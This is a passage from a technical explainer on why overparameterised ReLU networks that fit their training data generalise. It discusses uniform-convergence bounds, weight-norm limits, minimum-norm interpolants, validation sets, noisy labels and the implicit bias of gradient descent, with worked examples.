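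Choosing a smaller class restores the guarantee but leaves open which small class to choose. In the example with whole numbers, the 361 functions $a_1x+a_0$ form a class that contains f(x) = x, and the 361 functions $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ form a class that contains the rival function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that uniform convergence gives the same guarantee for both. More generally, adding one fixed function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, unchanged, so a class built around a sawtooth is no more complex by this measure than the same class built around the true function. However, the guarantee requires choosing the class before seeing the data, so the class can't be built around a sawtooth fitted to the training points.

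### Restricting the class to networks that training produces

Perhaps the class should contain only the networks that gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this idea on inputs with 1,000 coordinates, where the two categories lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. They trained shallow ReLU networks with 100,000 neurons on $N$ examples, with $N$ between 4,096 and 65,536. Training minimised the cross-entropy loss and stopped when 99% of the examples had a margin (the correct category's score minus the other's) of at least 10, so the training loss was not exactly zero. The test error was small and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

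Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training input straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The labels in this mirrored set are correct, yet the network misclassified every point in it, even when there were about 60,000. Because the inputs are uniform on each sphere, the mirrored set has the same distribution as the original training set.

The common two-sided form of uniform convergence bounds |R − L|. The bound can exclude a small share of possible data sets, but they must be the same ones for every network. Each data set S has an equally likely mirror image S′, so excluding a small share still leaves many pairs with both sets included. For such a pair, the network trained on S has a small risk ε but an error of 100% on S′. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, which is nearly useless for an error rate.

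They prove the same effect for a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on each example adds that example's noise to the weights. At a training input, the label times the output is about 4 from the signal plus 32 from the memorised noise. At a fresh input, the noise contributes zero on average, with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{N/D}$, so the signal determines the category when D is much larger than N, the number of training examples. Reversing the sign of the noise in a training input changes the 32 to −32, so the total is about −28 and the classifier picks the wrong category.

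Sawtooth networks make the largest gap infinite, but training might never produce one. Nagarajan and Kolter's result adds to this existence argument because it excludes such networks. Every network in their class has a small test error, yet two-sided uniform convergence still fails. However, their experiment does not produce a zero-loss network that generalises badly. It also differs from the familiar finding that small changes to test inputs can fool a network, because the misclassified inputs must correspond to the training inputs, as Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains.

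Nagarajan and Kolter also checked published bounds that depend on the trained weights. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the test error of five-layer networks fell like $N^{-0.43}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The two bounds they plotted grew at least as fast as $N^{0.68}$ when training used one example at a time, though their scaling with $N$ improved with larger batches.

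### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the result on the spheres to the network's output bias. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the sign never changes along a ray from the origin. The two categories, however, differ only in their distance along such rays. Suppose that the only bias is the output bias c, and that the output at a training input on the inner sphere is 10. At the mirrored input on the outer sphere it is

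$$1.1\,(10-c)+c=11-0.1\,c,$$

which has the wrong sign unless c is above 110. Bachmann and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks have sharp thresholds of this kind. With a larger output bias, the misclassification disappeared in their experiments, including those on networks of width 1,000, and in the infinitely wide networks more data also removed it. They conclude that the effect does not carry over directly to other data sets. Their analysis leaves the theorem about the linear classifier intact.

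A second reply is that a bound on the absolute value |R − L| rules out more than a user needs. The network has low risk but high error on the mirrored set, which is harmless. A user only needs to rule out a low training loss with a high risk. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, though they add that existing techniques essentially bound both sides.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that a one-sided guarantee can succeed. For linear regression with noisy labels and far more coordinates than examples, it bounds the risk of all zero-loss predictors whose weights have a limited norm. Zero loss and a small norm are together enough for good generalisation in this setting, but neither is enough alone. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends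 the approach to arbitrary classes of linear predictors on Gaussian data. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that even the one-sided gap would grow without limit if the zero-loss condition were dropped, and Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved this.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) instead applies uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned predictor. In linear regression, the substitute is the predictor that the same method would learn from labels without noise. A separate bound on the differences between the two predictors then gives a bound on the learned predictor's risk.

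### A bound that uses the weights and the test points

A guarantee can also cover every zero-loss network if it is allowed to differ from one network to the next. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, prove one that involves no probability. For a shallow zero-loss network and m test points $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$, it becomes

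$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\max(1,\|w\|)^2\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\min_i\big(|V(\tilde x_j-x_i)|+|\tilde y_j-y_i|\big)^2.$$

Here $\|w\|$ is the length of the vector of output weights, and $V$ is the matrix whose rows are the input weights $v_k$. The proof starts from a training point $x_i$, where the network is exactly right. Moving from $x_i$ to $\tilde x_j$ changes the inputs to the ReLUs by $V(\tilde x_j-x_i)$ and the output by at most $\|w\|$ times the length of that change. The difference between the two labels accounts for the rest of the error. Bapu and colleagues assume that no layer is wider than the one before it, but this step does not need that assumption.

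For a sawtooth network, $\|w\|$ is the term that becomes large. One output weight is M and the other N − 1 are ±2M, so $\|w\|=M\sqrt{4N-3}$, or about 20.6 million in the five-neuron example. The input weights stay at length 1, and the distances between training and test points do not depend on M. Shrinking the output weights and enlarging the input weights to compensate makes V large instead.

In the two-point example with uniform test inputs, the sum over test points averages about 0.49 for every t. The bound for the true function is therefore about 0.49, although the function's risk is zero. For the sawtooth at t = 2,000,000, the bound is about 9.7 trillion and the actual risk is 333 billion. The bound is loose for both networks, but it correctly provides no useful guarantee for the sawtooth.

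Bapu and colleagues compared the bound with test errors on MNIST, using 20 to 200 training images and only 20 test images. The bound was on average 1.22 times the test error for zero-loss networks that they constructed directly, with $\|w\|=1$, and 34.5 times for networks trained from random weights. The bound can't be computed from the training data alone because it also contains the test labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the test error directly. Without the test labels, one has to assume a limit on how quickly the true function changes.

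### What fresh data add

Testing a sawtooth on a few new random inputs is very likely to expose it. If its output exceeds 9999 in absolute value on more than 99% of the cube, one new uniform input will land in that region with probability above 0.99. The chance that m independent inputs all miss the region is below $0.01^m$, which is one in a million for three inputs. The inputs don't need labels if it is known that no true value is larger than 1.

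Milder failures take more points. Suppose we count an output as wrong if its error exceeds some tolerance, and let p be the network's error rate on the test distribution. Among m fresh labelled points, the observed share of errors $\hat p$ satisfies Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05. This requires m ≥ ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 points, regardless of the number of neurons, training points or input coordinates. These m points must come from the test distribution and play no part in choosing the network.

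Squared risk has no such guarantee, because it has no upper limit. Adding a spike of height $10^{12}$ and half-width $10^{-18}$ to an otherwise perfect network on [−1, 1] raises the squared risk to about 333,000. The chance that any of 740 uniform test inputs lands on the spike is below $10^{-15}$.

Mücke and Steinwart's good and bad networks fit the same data with the same architecture, and in 2019 they remarked that there was no statistically sound way to tell such networks apart using only the training set. The only method they knew was to compare candidates on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. If the candidates are a suitable finite set of their good networks, picking the one with the lowest validation error achieves the best possible learning rate. For networks trained by gradient descent, a validation set can still identify the best candidate, but they point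 out that one cannot tell from theory whether any candidate is good. Gastpar and colleagues call validation a measurement after the fact, which gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

Comparing many networks on the same points needs a larger validation set. For 1,000 networks chosen in advance, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding the failure probabilities raises the number of points needed from about 740 to about 2,120. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of networks, but no finite number of points is enough for every zero-loss network at once.

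Ebtekar and colleagues describe drawing random fits until one passes validation. In their example with whole numbers, suppose five of the 16 unseen inputs form the validation set. A random function that fits the training data gets all five right with probability 1 in 2,476,099, so a few million draws will probably produce one that passes. That function still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right at each of the other 11 inputs.

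Adding the fresh points to the training set has a similar effect. N + m neurons can fit all N + m points and still be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. For example, suppose $f^*(x)=x$ and there are five original points and 740 new ones. A sawtooth with 745 neurons and slope 745 million fits every point exactly, but its output again exceeds 9999 in absolute value on at least 99% of the interval.

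## Does limiting the size of the weights remove the bad networks?

The sawtooth that fits all 745 points has output weights of up to 1.49 billion. To be wrong by a huge amount on almost every input, a network needs either enormous weights or an enormous number of moderate ones. If the labels are noiseless and the true function is not too steep, limiting the total size of the weights guarantees a bound on the error that a network with zero training loss makes on new inputs, and this bound shrinks with more data.

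### What a kink costs

In a network with one input coordinate, the slope changes by $w_k|v_k|$ at the kink of neuron k. In a sawtooth network, the slope changes by 2M at each of the N − 1 kinks. With five points and M = 5,000,000, these changes total 40 million. In the two-point example, the slope changes once, by 2t.

Rescaling a neuron moves size from one layer to the other but leaves the function and the product $|w_k||v_k|$ unchanged. The sum of squares does change, because

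$$\tfrac12\big(w_k^2+|v_k|^2\big)=|w_k||v_k|+\tfrac12\big(|w_k|-|v_k|\big)^2.$$

The left-hand side is lowest when the two layers are balanced, with $|w_k|=|v_k|$, and it then equals the size of the slope change. If a single neuron changes the slope by 10 million, its balanced input and output weights are each about 3,162 in magnitude.

Define the weight cost of a network as

$$C=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^n\big(w_k^2+|v_k|^2\big),$$

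which leaves out the biases. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that the lowest cost of representing a function f on the whole line, with any number of neurons, is

$$\max\Big(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\Big).$$

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute slope changes at all the kinks. If the neurons are balanced and have separate kinks, the size of the weights equals this sum. If neurons share a kink, their slope changes can partly cancel, so the size of the weights can exceed the sum but never fall below it.

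The other term is needed because a straight line has no kinks but still requires neurons. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are on, and the slope is the sum of their $w_k|v_k|$. Far to the left, only the left-facing neurons are on, and the slope is minus the corresponding sum over them. Adding the two slopes therefore combines the terms $w_k|v_k|$ with plus and minus signs, and the result cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values. For example, $f(x)=x$ equals $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, for which the sum of absolute values is 2, and the slopes at the two ends also add up to 2.

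When only the function's values on [−1, 1] matter, a network can continue outside the interval in whatever way keeps its weights smallest. For t ≥ 1, the smallest network weights that produce $f_t$ on the interval extend its two lines and have size 2t. With t = 2,000,000, that is 4 million, compared with 1 for the true function. Similarly, the smallest weight size for a sawtooth with slopes M and −M is 2M(N − 1).

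Using more neurons does not lower the sum of squared weights. Replacing a balanced neuron with 100 copies whose weights are all ten times smaller gives the same function and the same sum. Because the individual weights shrink, limiting the size of each one is not enough to remove the bad networks. With 40 million neurons, no weight in the five-point sawtooth needs to exceed 1.

A large total slope change does not always mean a high risk. The earlier spike, with a height of one million and a half-width of $10^{-18}$, has a total slope change of $4\times10^{24}$, but it is so narrow that the squared risk is only 0.0000003. The two-point network at t = 2,000,000 has a far smaller total slope change and a risk of 333 billion. The network with tents that gets the sign wrong on about 99% of the interval has a total slope change of only about 800. A limit of one million on the total slope change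 would therefore exclude the harmless spike and the sawtooth but allow the network with the reversed signs.

### An error bound for small weights

Suppose the true function $f^*$ has a slope of at most $L$ in absolute value, and a zero-loss network $f$ has a total slope change of at most $R$. Then the error in a gap of length $h$ between neighbouring training inputs is at most $(2L+R)h/2$.

1. Both functions have the same values at the ends of the gap. The average slope of f across it, s, is therefore also the average slope of $f^*$, so $|s|\le L$.
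2. The slope of f cannot be above its average everywhere in the gap, or below it everywhere. If it is above s at some input, it is at most s at another, and the difference between the two slopes is at most R. The same argument works below s, so the slope of f never exceeds L + R in absolute value.
3. The error $f-f^*$ therefore changes at a rate of at most $L+(L+R)=2L+R$.
4. The error is zero at both ends of the gap, and every input in the gap is within h/2 of an end.

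The cost C is never below the total slope change, so limiting C also limits R. If L = 1 and R = 10, then 121 evenly spaced training points from −1 to 1 guarantee an error of at most 0.1 everywhere on the interval. If the interval extends beyond the outermost training inputs, the error there is at most $2L+R$ times the distance to the nearest training input.

A network also has to divide its total slope change among the gaps. Applying the bound to each gap separately and averaging gives, for evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, a mean absolute error of at most

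$$Lh+\frac{Rh^2}{4}.$$

This gives a minimum total slope change for the 99% failure described by Heiss and colleagues. If the true function lies between −1 and 1 with L = 1, a network whose output exceeds 9999 in absolute value on 99% of the interval has a mean error of about 9,900 or more. Since h = 2/(N − 1), its total slope change must be at least about $9{,}900\,(N-1)^2$, which is roughly 158,000 for five points and 24 million for 50. The sawtooth with the slope chosen earlier has an even larger total slope change, 40 million for five points and 4.9 billion for 50. Under any fixed limit on the weights, enough evenly spaced data rules out every network this bad, whereas without a limit no finite amount of data does.

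The limit on weight size does not have to rise with N. With noiseless labels, the true function $f^*$ fits every training set, so zero loss never requires larger weights than those of $f^*$. A fixed limit still relies on an assumption about $f^*$, since a limit of 10 would also exclude $f^*$ if it were a steep sawtooth.

### Inputs with several coordinates

Part of the argument also holds for inputs with several coordinates. Neuron k can change the output at a rate of at most $|w_k||v_k|$ per unit of distance, so the whole network's rate of change is at most $C$. The error at any input is therefore at most $(L + C)$ times the distance to the nearest training input. With many coordinates, that distance shrinks slowly as training points are added. With ten coordinates, halving it throughout the cube takes about 1,000 times as many training points.

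The minimum weight size needed to represent a function $f$ is harder to express exactly in $d$ dimensions than in one. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) shows that, apart from a linear part, it is roughly the $L^1$ norm of the Radon transform of $\Delta^{(d+1)/2}f$. The Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate, and the Radon transform integrates a function over every hyperplane. For smooth bumps of a fixed height, the minimum weight size is inversely proportional to the radius. It is infinite for a pyramid on a flat plain, which no shallow network can represent.

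Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, study fits on the unit ball under a more lenient norm, which gives a discount to neurons that are active only on a small cap near the edge. Let h now be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest training input. For ReLU networks and small enough h, they prove that the $L^2$ error of the zero-loss fit with the smallest norm is at most a constant times

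$$h^{3/4}\,\|f^*\|,$$

where $\|f^*\|$ is the same norm of the true function. The rate also holds for every zero-loss network whose norm is at most a fixed multiple of this. It is the best possible in the worst case if the training inputs keep a distance proportional to h from the edge. It is slower than h because a discounted neuron can be steep in the rim that no training input reaches.

### The cheapest fit between two training points

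The zero-loss networks with the smallest weight norm are called minimum-norm fits. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives one of them, if the slopes beyond the outermost points are chosen well. There are usually others. Savarese and colleagues also trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both reached the lowest possible norm, 4.35, but computed different functions.

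Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, describes all the minimum-norm fits for networks that have an extra term $ax+b$ whose coefficients do not count towards the cost. Draw the straight lines between neighbouring points and note at each interior point whether the slope rises, falls or stays the same. Then:

- Up to the second point and from the second-to-last point onwards, the fit follows the straight line through the two outermost points.
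- In a gap where the slope rises at one end and falls at the other, or does not change at one of the ends, the fit is a straight line.
- Where the slope rises at both ends, the fit is convex. It lies on or below the straight line across the gap and on or above the extended lines from the two neighbouring gaps. Where the slope falls at both ends, the same holds upside down.

These rules follow from minimising the total slope change. If the slope rose and then fell within a gap, replacing that stretch with a straight line would fit the same points with less slope change. The slope can therefore only rise or only fall within a gap.

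If $f^*(x)=x^2$ and the training inputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the straight lines joining neighbouring points have slopes −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The slope therefore rises at every interior point, and the total slope change is 3. At x = −0.25, a minimum-norm fit can have any value from −0.125 to 0.125, and the true value is 0.0625. For five points on a straight line, such as those of the earlier sawtooth, the only minimum-norm fit is that line.

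Under these rules, a minimum-norm fit is never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring training points. For noiseless data that slope is at most L, so the error is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training input. With inputs at 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, Hanin obtains an error of at most 2L/N everywhere on [0, 1]. The general bound $(2L+R)h/2$ may not shrink as N grows if the true function has many bends, because the total slope change needed to fit it can grow in proportion to N. Hanin's bound still shrinks because the fit in each gap depends only on nearby points.

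If only L is known about the function, no method can improve on this error bound by more than a constant factor. A function that is zero at all the training inputs can rise to L/(2N) or fall to −L/(2N) midway between two of them. The data are the same in both cases, so every method is off by at least L/(2N) in one of them. If the inputs are random, the largest gap and the error bound both grow by a factor of about log N.

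### Choosing among equally cheap fits

Including the hidden biases in the weight penalty makes the minimum-norm fit unique, as Joshi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. A kink at $x$ then adds $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ times the size of its slope change to the penalty. Two kinks that bend the same way add more than one kink with their combined effect, so the fit uses fewer kinks where the data allow it.

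Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, minimise the sum of $|w_kv_k|^p$ with p between 0 and 1. When the input has one coordinate and the linear term is unpenalised, every solution is also a minimum-norm fit in the ordinary sense (p = 1) and needs at most N − 2 neurons. For almost every p the solution is unique, and when p is small enough it has the fewest neurons of any zero-loss network.

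Minimising only the number of neurons would not prevent blow-up. Suppose $f^*(x)=1-2|x|$ and the training points are (−0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). These points do not lie on a line, so a fit needs at least one kink. One fit with a single kink follows the line $1-2x$ from the right through the points at 0.5 and 0, then bends just to the right of −0.5. Left of the kink, the graph falls steeply through the point at −0.5. If its slope there is 1,000,000, the output at x = −1 is −500,000, and the error is huge on almost a quarter of [−1, 1]. The slope can be made as large as we like without adding a kink. The penalty of Nakhleh and Nowak rules out this network because it depends on the size of the slope change as well as the number of kinks.

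Classification allows more freedom, since a fit only has to satisfy $y_if(x_i)\ge1$ for labels of 1 and −1. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes all the minimum-norm classifiers for data whose label switches at least three times, under a mild condition on where the switches lie. At every switch, the network passes through the two neighbouring labels. Its kinks lie inside runs of equal labels and bend the graph back towards zero. There are generally infinitely many such classifiers if the norm leaves out the biases, but only one if it includes them. That one has a single kink in each run except the first and last.

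These classifiers therefore have the right sign throughout every run and change sign at the midpoint of each gap between runs. If the true category changes once in each of those gaps and nowhere else, a minimum-norm classifier is wrong on at most half of each gap. This excludes the networks with narrow tents that misclassify almost every new input.

Penalising the weights does not guarantee that training finds the fit with the lowest penalty. For the four points (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the lowest penalty is 6, but Drabik and colleagues found stationary points with penalties of 7 and 11, where no small change to the weights gives a first-order improvement. They prove that if the network has an unpenalised linear term, every such stationary point has the lowest possible penalty.

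### When the hidden layer stays random

Heiss and colleagues study a different kind of limit. They draw the hidden layer at random, keep it fixed, and add a penalty on the squares of the output weights to the training loss. For one input coordinate, they prove that as n grows, the resulting network converges to a smooth curve that they call an adapted regression spline. An ordinary smoothing spline is the function that minimises

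$$\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\int f''(x)^2\,dx,$$

where λ sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the curve smooth. The adapted version splits f into a part $f_+$ produced by right-facing neurons and a part $f_-$ produced by left-facing ones, and replaces the integral with

$$2g(0)\min_{f_++f_-=f}\left(\int\frac{f_+''(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx+\int\frac{f_-''(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx\right).$$

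The weight g(x) is half the density of kinks at x times the average squared input weight of the neurons with a kink there. The same bend in the curve adds less to the penalty where g is larger.

The square of f″ appears because the weight norm is smallest when a bend in the curve near x is spread over all the neurons with kinks nearby. The more of these neurons there are, the smaller each output weight can be. If a network can move its kinks, one sharp kink adds as much to the norm as several small ones in the same direction with the same total slope change. With a random hidden layer, a slope change of 2t spread evenly over a width δ contributes $(2t)^2/\delta$ to the integral of $f''(x)^2$. This contribution becomes very large for sharp kinks, and doubling t quadruples it.

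A limit on this penalty also gives an error bound. It limits the integral of $f''(x)^2$, say to Q, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the total slope change in a gap of length h to $\sqrt{hQ}$. For a zero-loss fit, the error in the gap is at most

$$\big(2L+\sqrt{hQ}\big)\,\frac h2.$$

For any positive λ, the spline usually misses the training points slightly, but in the limit as λ shrinks to zero it passes through them. Gradient descent on the output weights approaches the same kind of fit without a penalty if those weights start at zero.

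The theorem assumes that the kinks fall in a bounded range and that their density there stays above a positive minimum. It gives no figure for how many neurons are enough. In an experiment with 16 noisy values of $\sin(\pi x)$ and 4,096 neurons, the penalised network and the ordinary smoothing spline almost coincided on [−1, 1].

### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, the slope between neighbouring training points can exceed L. If two inputs are a distance h apart and their labels differ by 1 because of noise, the line between them has slope 1/h. Fitting such labels exactly requires a larger total slope change as data accumulate. Suppose the true function is zero and N evenly spaced points on [−1, 1] have labels that alternate between −1 and 1. Every zero-loss fit then has a total slope change of at least 2(N − 1)(N − 2), which is 19,404 for 100 points. Any fixed limit on the weights therefore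 excludes all zero-loss networks, good and bad, once N is large enough.

Choosing the fit with the smallest weight norm does not rule out bad networks. Take the inputs 0, 0.01, 0.51 and 0.52 with labels −1, 1, 1 and −1, and again let the true function be zero. The line through the first two points has slope 200, and the line through the last two has slope −200. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines keeps the output at 1 across the middle gap. Extending the two outer lines until they meet instead gives a spike of height 51 at x = 0.26. Both fits have a total slope change of 400, so both are minimum-norm fits if the biases and an added linear term don't count towards the norm. If the biases do count, the spike has the smaller norm, because it has one kink instead of two.

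Joshi and colleagues show that, for random inputs and noisy labels, such spikes make the mean squared error of the minimum-norm fit tend to infinity while its mean absolute error stays bounded. They also prove that joining the points with straight lines keeps both errors bounded. If the biases are free, the two fits have the same norm, so a small norm does not determine whether the mean squared error stays bounded.

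The difference between the two errors depends on how often tall spikes occur. Let the three gaps between four neighbouring inputs have lengths a, b and c, in order. For an unlucky pattern of labels, the spike in the middle gap has a height proportional to b/max(a, c), so its contribution to the mean pth power of the error is roughly

$$\frac{b^{\,p+1}}{\max(a,c)^p}.$$

A spike is tall only if a and c are both small compared with b. The chance that both are below some small ε times their typical length is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Tall spikes are therefore rare enough for the average contribution to stay finite when p is below 2, but not when p is 2 or more.

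At each end of the interval, the line through the two outermost training points continues to the edge, so a single short gap between them can produce a large error. The chance that this gap is below ε times its typical length is proportional to ε. As a result, even the mean absolute error is infinite when averaged over all possible training sets, though it is moderate for most of them.

These failures come from requiring the network to fit wrong labels exactly. Joshi and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the risk approaches the best possible value when training balances the loss against the size of the weights instead of requiring zero loss.

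## Does gradient descent end at the bad networks?

Gradient descent usually starts from small random weights, and at each step it subtracts the gradient of the training loss, multiplied by the step size α, from the weights. When the labels are correct, training from such a start rarely ends in practice at a network that predicts no better than chance. From a badly chosen start, however, gradient descent can end at a zero-loss network that generalises poorly, and this can't be detected from the training loss.

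Work on step sizes usually halves the loss to

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

which leaves the zero-loss networks the same. The formulas below use this version unless stated otherwise.

### Training only the output layer

Keep the two hidden neurons of the two-point example fixed and train only the output weights and the output bias, $(w_1,w_2,c)$. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the network's errors at the left and right training inputs, the gradient is

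$$\tfrac12\big[e_1\,(0.5,\,0,\,1)+e_2\,(1.5,\,0.5,\,1)\big].$$

Both vectors are perpendicular to the free direction $(1,-2,-0.5)$, so the gradient has no component along it, whatever the errors are. Training therefore never changes the weights' component in that direction.

The zero-loss settings are $(1,0,-1)+t\,(1,-2,-0.5)$, and their dot product with the free direction is $1.5+5.25t$. If all three weights start at zero, the dot product stays at zero during training, so training ends at $t=-1.5/5.25=-2/7$. The resulting network has slope 5/7 to the left of zero and 9/7 to the right, and its risk is about 0.007.

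Now shift the start by s along the free direction, to $s\,(1,-2,-0.5)$. The dot product starts at 5.25s and stays there, so training ends at

$$t=s-\tfrac27.$$

The shift doesn't affect the outputs at the training points, so the two runs have the same errors, gradients and loss at every step. With s = 2,000,000, the loss falls to zero exactly as it does from a start at zero, but the final network has a risk of about 333 billion.

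An ordinary random initialisation would not produce that start, because its weight vector has a length of about 4.6 million. If the three starting weights are independent normal random numbers with standard deviation 1, the shift s has a standard deviation of only 0.44, and the average risk after training is about 0.02.

The same holds for any fixed hidden layer that can fit the data. Gradient descent with a small enough step size ends at

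$$f_{\text{end}}=f_{\text{min}}+\big(f_{\text{start}}-\tilde f_{\text{start}}\big),$$

where $f_{\text{min}}$ is the fit to the labels with the smallest output weights, and $\tilde f_{\text{start}}$ is the fit with the smallest output weights to the starting network's own outputs at the training points. The term in brackets is zero at every training point. Training removes the part of the starting function that the data can detect and leaves the rest in place.

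### A start near zero acts like a weight penalty

Heiss and colleagues use this property to explain why trained networks avoid the bad solutions. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the output weights of a network with a random hidden layer. All output weights start at zero, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. After training for time T, the network is close to the one that minimises the same loss plus 1/T times the sum of squared output weights. They prove that the difference between the two networks, and between their slopes, tends to zero on any bounded region as T grows. Longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty, and in the limit both networks become the zero-loss fit with the smallest output weights. For one input coordinate and many neurons, this fit is the smooth spline described earlier.

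The two-point example shows how close the match is at a finite time. The errors at the two training points split into a fast-shrinking pattern, in which both errors have the same sign, and a slower one, in which they have opposite signs. By T = 1, gradient flow has fitted 99.99% of the faster pattern and 45% of the slower one. A penalty of 1/T = 1 would fit only 82% and 23%. For finite times, Heiss and colleagues suggest a penalty of $1/(2T(e-1))$, which is about 0.29 at T = 1 and fits 94% and 50%.

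Patterns that alternate between neighbouring inputs are slow to fit because their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel. This may help explain why the run with 100 neurons and 100 noisy points, described at the beginning, stopped short of zero loss. Heiss and colleagues say that stopping early helps protect against bad networks, but that gradient descent can reach zero loss if it runs for long enough. Which zero-loss network gradient descent reaches is therefore more important than whether it stops early, especially when the labels are exact.

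Their theorem doesn't cover that run, which used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate of the gradient. Rescaling can give the update a component along a free direction. In the two-point example with all weights at zero, the gradient is $(-0.25,-0.125,0)$. Adam's first step moves $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, so it has a component along the free direction $(1,-2,-0.5)$.

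The theorem also leaves the hidden layer untrained. When both layers are trained, starting near zero doesn't always lead to the fit with the smallest weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an earlier counterexample with three training points and three input coordinates. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular to each other, gradient flow finds the smallest-weight fit. For data with many coordinates, the paper works out where gradient descent ends for networks with one or two neurons and how far this is from the smallest-weight fit.

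### Training both layers

The step size α has a different effect once the hidden layer can change. Near a minimum, gradient descent depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − αλ, so the distance grows if λ is larger than 2/α. A minimum is called stable when the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/α, because gradient descent can then stay near it.

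With a fixed hidden layer, the Hessian is the same at every zero-loss network, so the step size cannot favour one over another. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) makes this point about models that are linear in the trained weights. When both layers are trained, the Hessian also contains derivatives with respect to the input weights and hidden biases, which are large when the output weights are large.

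Take the second neuron of the two-point example, which switches on at x = 0. Call its output weight w and its input weight v, so that $|wv|=2t$ for positive t. At the right training input, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to w, v and the neuron's bias are v/2, w/2 and w. At the left input the neuron is off and all three are zero. At a zero-loss network, the Hessian is the average over the training points of the gradient of the output times its own transpose. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore at least

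$$\frac12\Big(\frac{v^2}{4}+\frac{5w^2}{4}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt5}{4}\,|wv|=\frac{\sqrt5}{2}\,t\;>\;t.$$

The middle step holds however the product is split between w and v, so the bound still applies if the neuron is rescaled. With a step size of 0.1, a stable minimum needs an eigenvalue of at most 20, so t must be below 20. Including the first neuron and the output bias lowers the limit to about 6.

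If t is 2,000,000 and the loss is exactly zero, the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move. But with a step size of 0.1, a tiny disturbance along the direction of greatest curvature grows by a factor of about 200,000 or more in one step.

Other pairs of neurons can compute the same function at a lower curvature. Suppose both kinks are at x = 0 and the neurons face in opposite directions. With balanced weights, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.25 + 0.56t for t ≥ 1, so the network is stable at a step size of 0.1 for t up to about 33.5. At that value of t, its risk is about 94. The limit is far below 2,000,000, but with only two training points a stable network can still be quite bad.

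### A limit on slope changes

A similar calculation works for any zero-loss network. The largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient over the training points. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. For neuron k, let $\rho_k$ be the share of training inputs at which it is on, $m_k$ the average distance of those inputs from its kink, and $\mu_k$ their average position. Its contribution is

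$$\rho_k^2\big(|v_k|^2m_k^2+w_k^2(1+|\mu_k|^2)\big)\;\ge\;2|w_k||v_k|\,\gamma_k,\qquad \gamma_k=\rho_k^2\,m_k\sqrt{1+|\mu_k|^2}.$$

Adding the contributions and requiring the eigenvalue to be at most 2/α gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^n|w_k||v_k|\,\gamma_k\;\le\;\frac1\alpha-\frac12.$$

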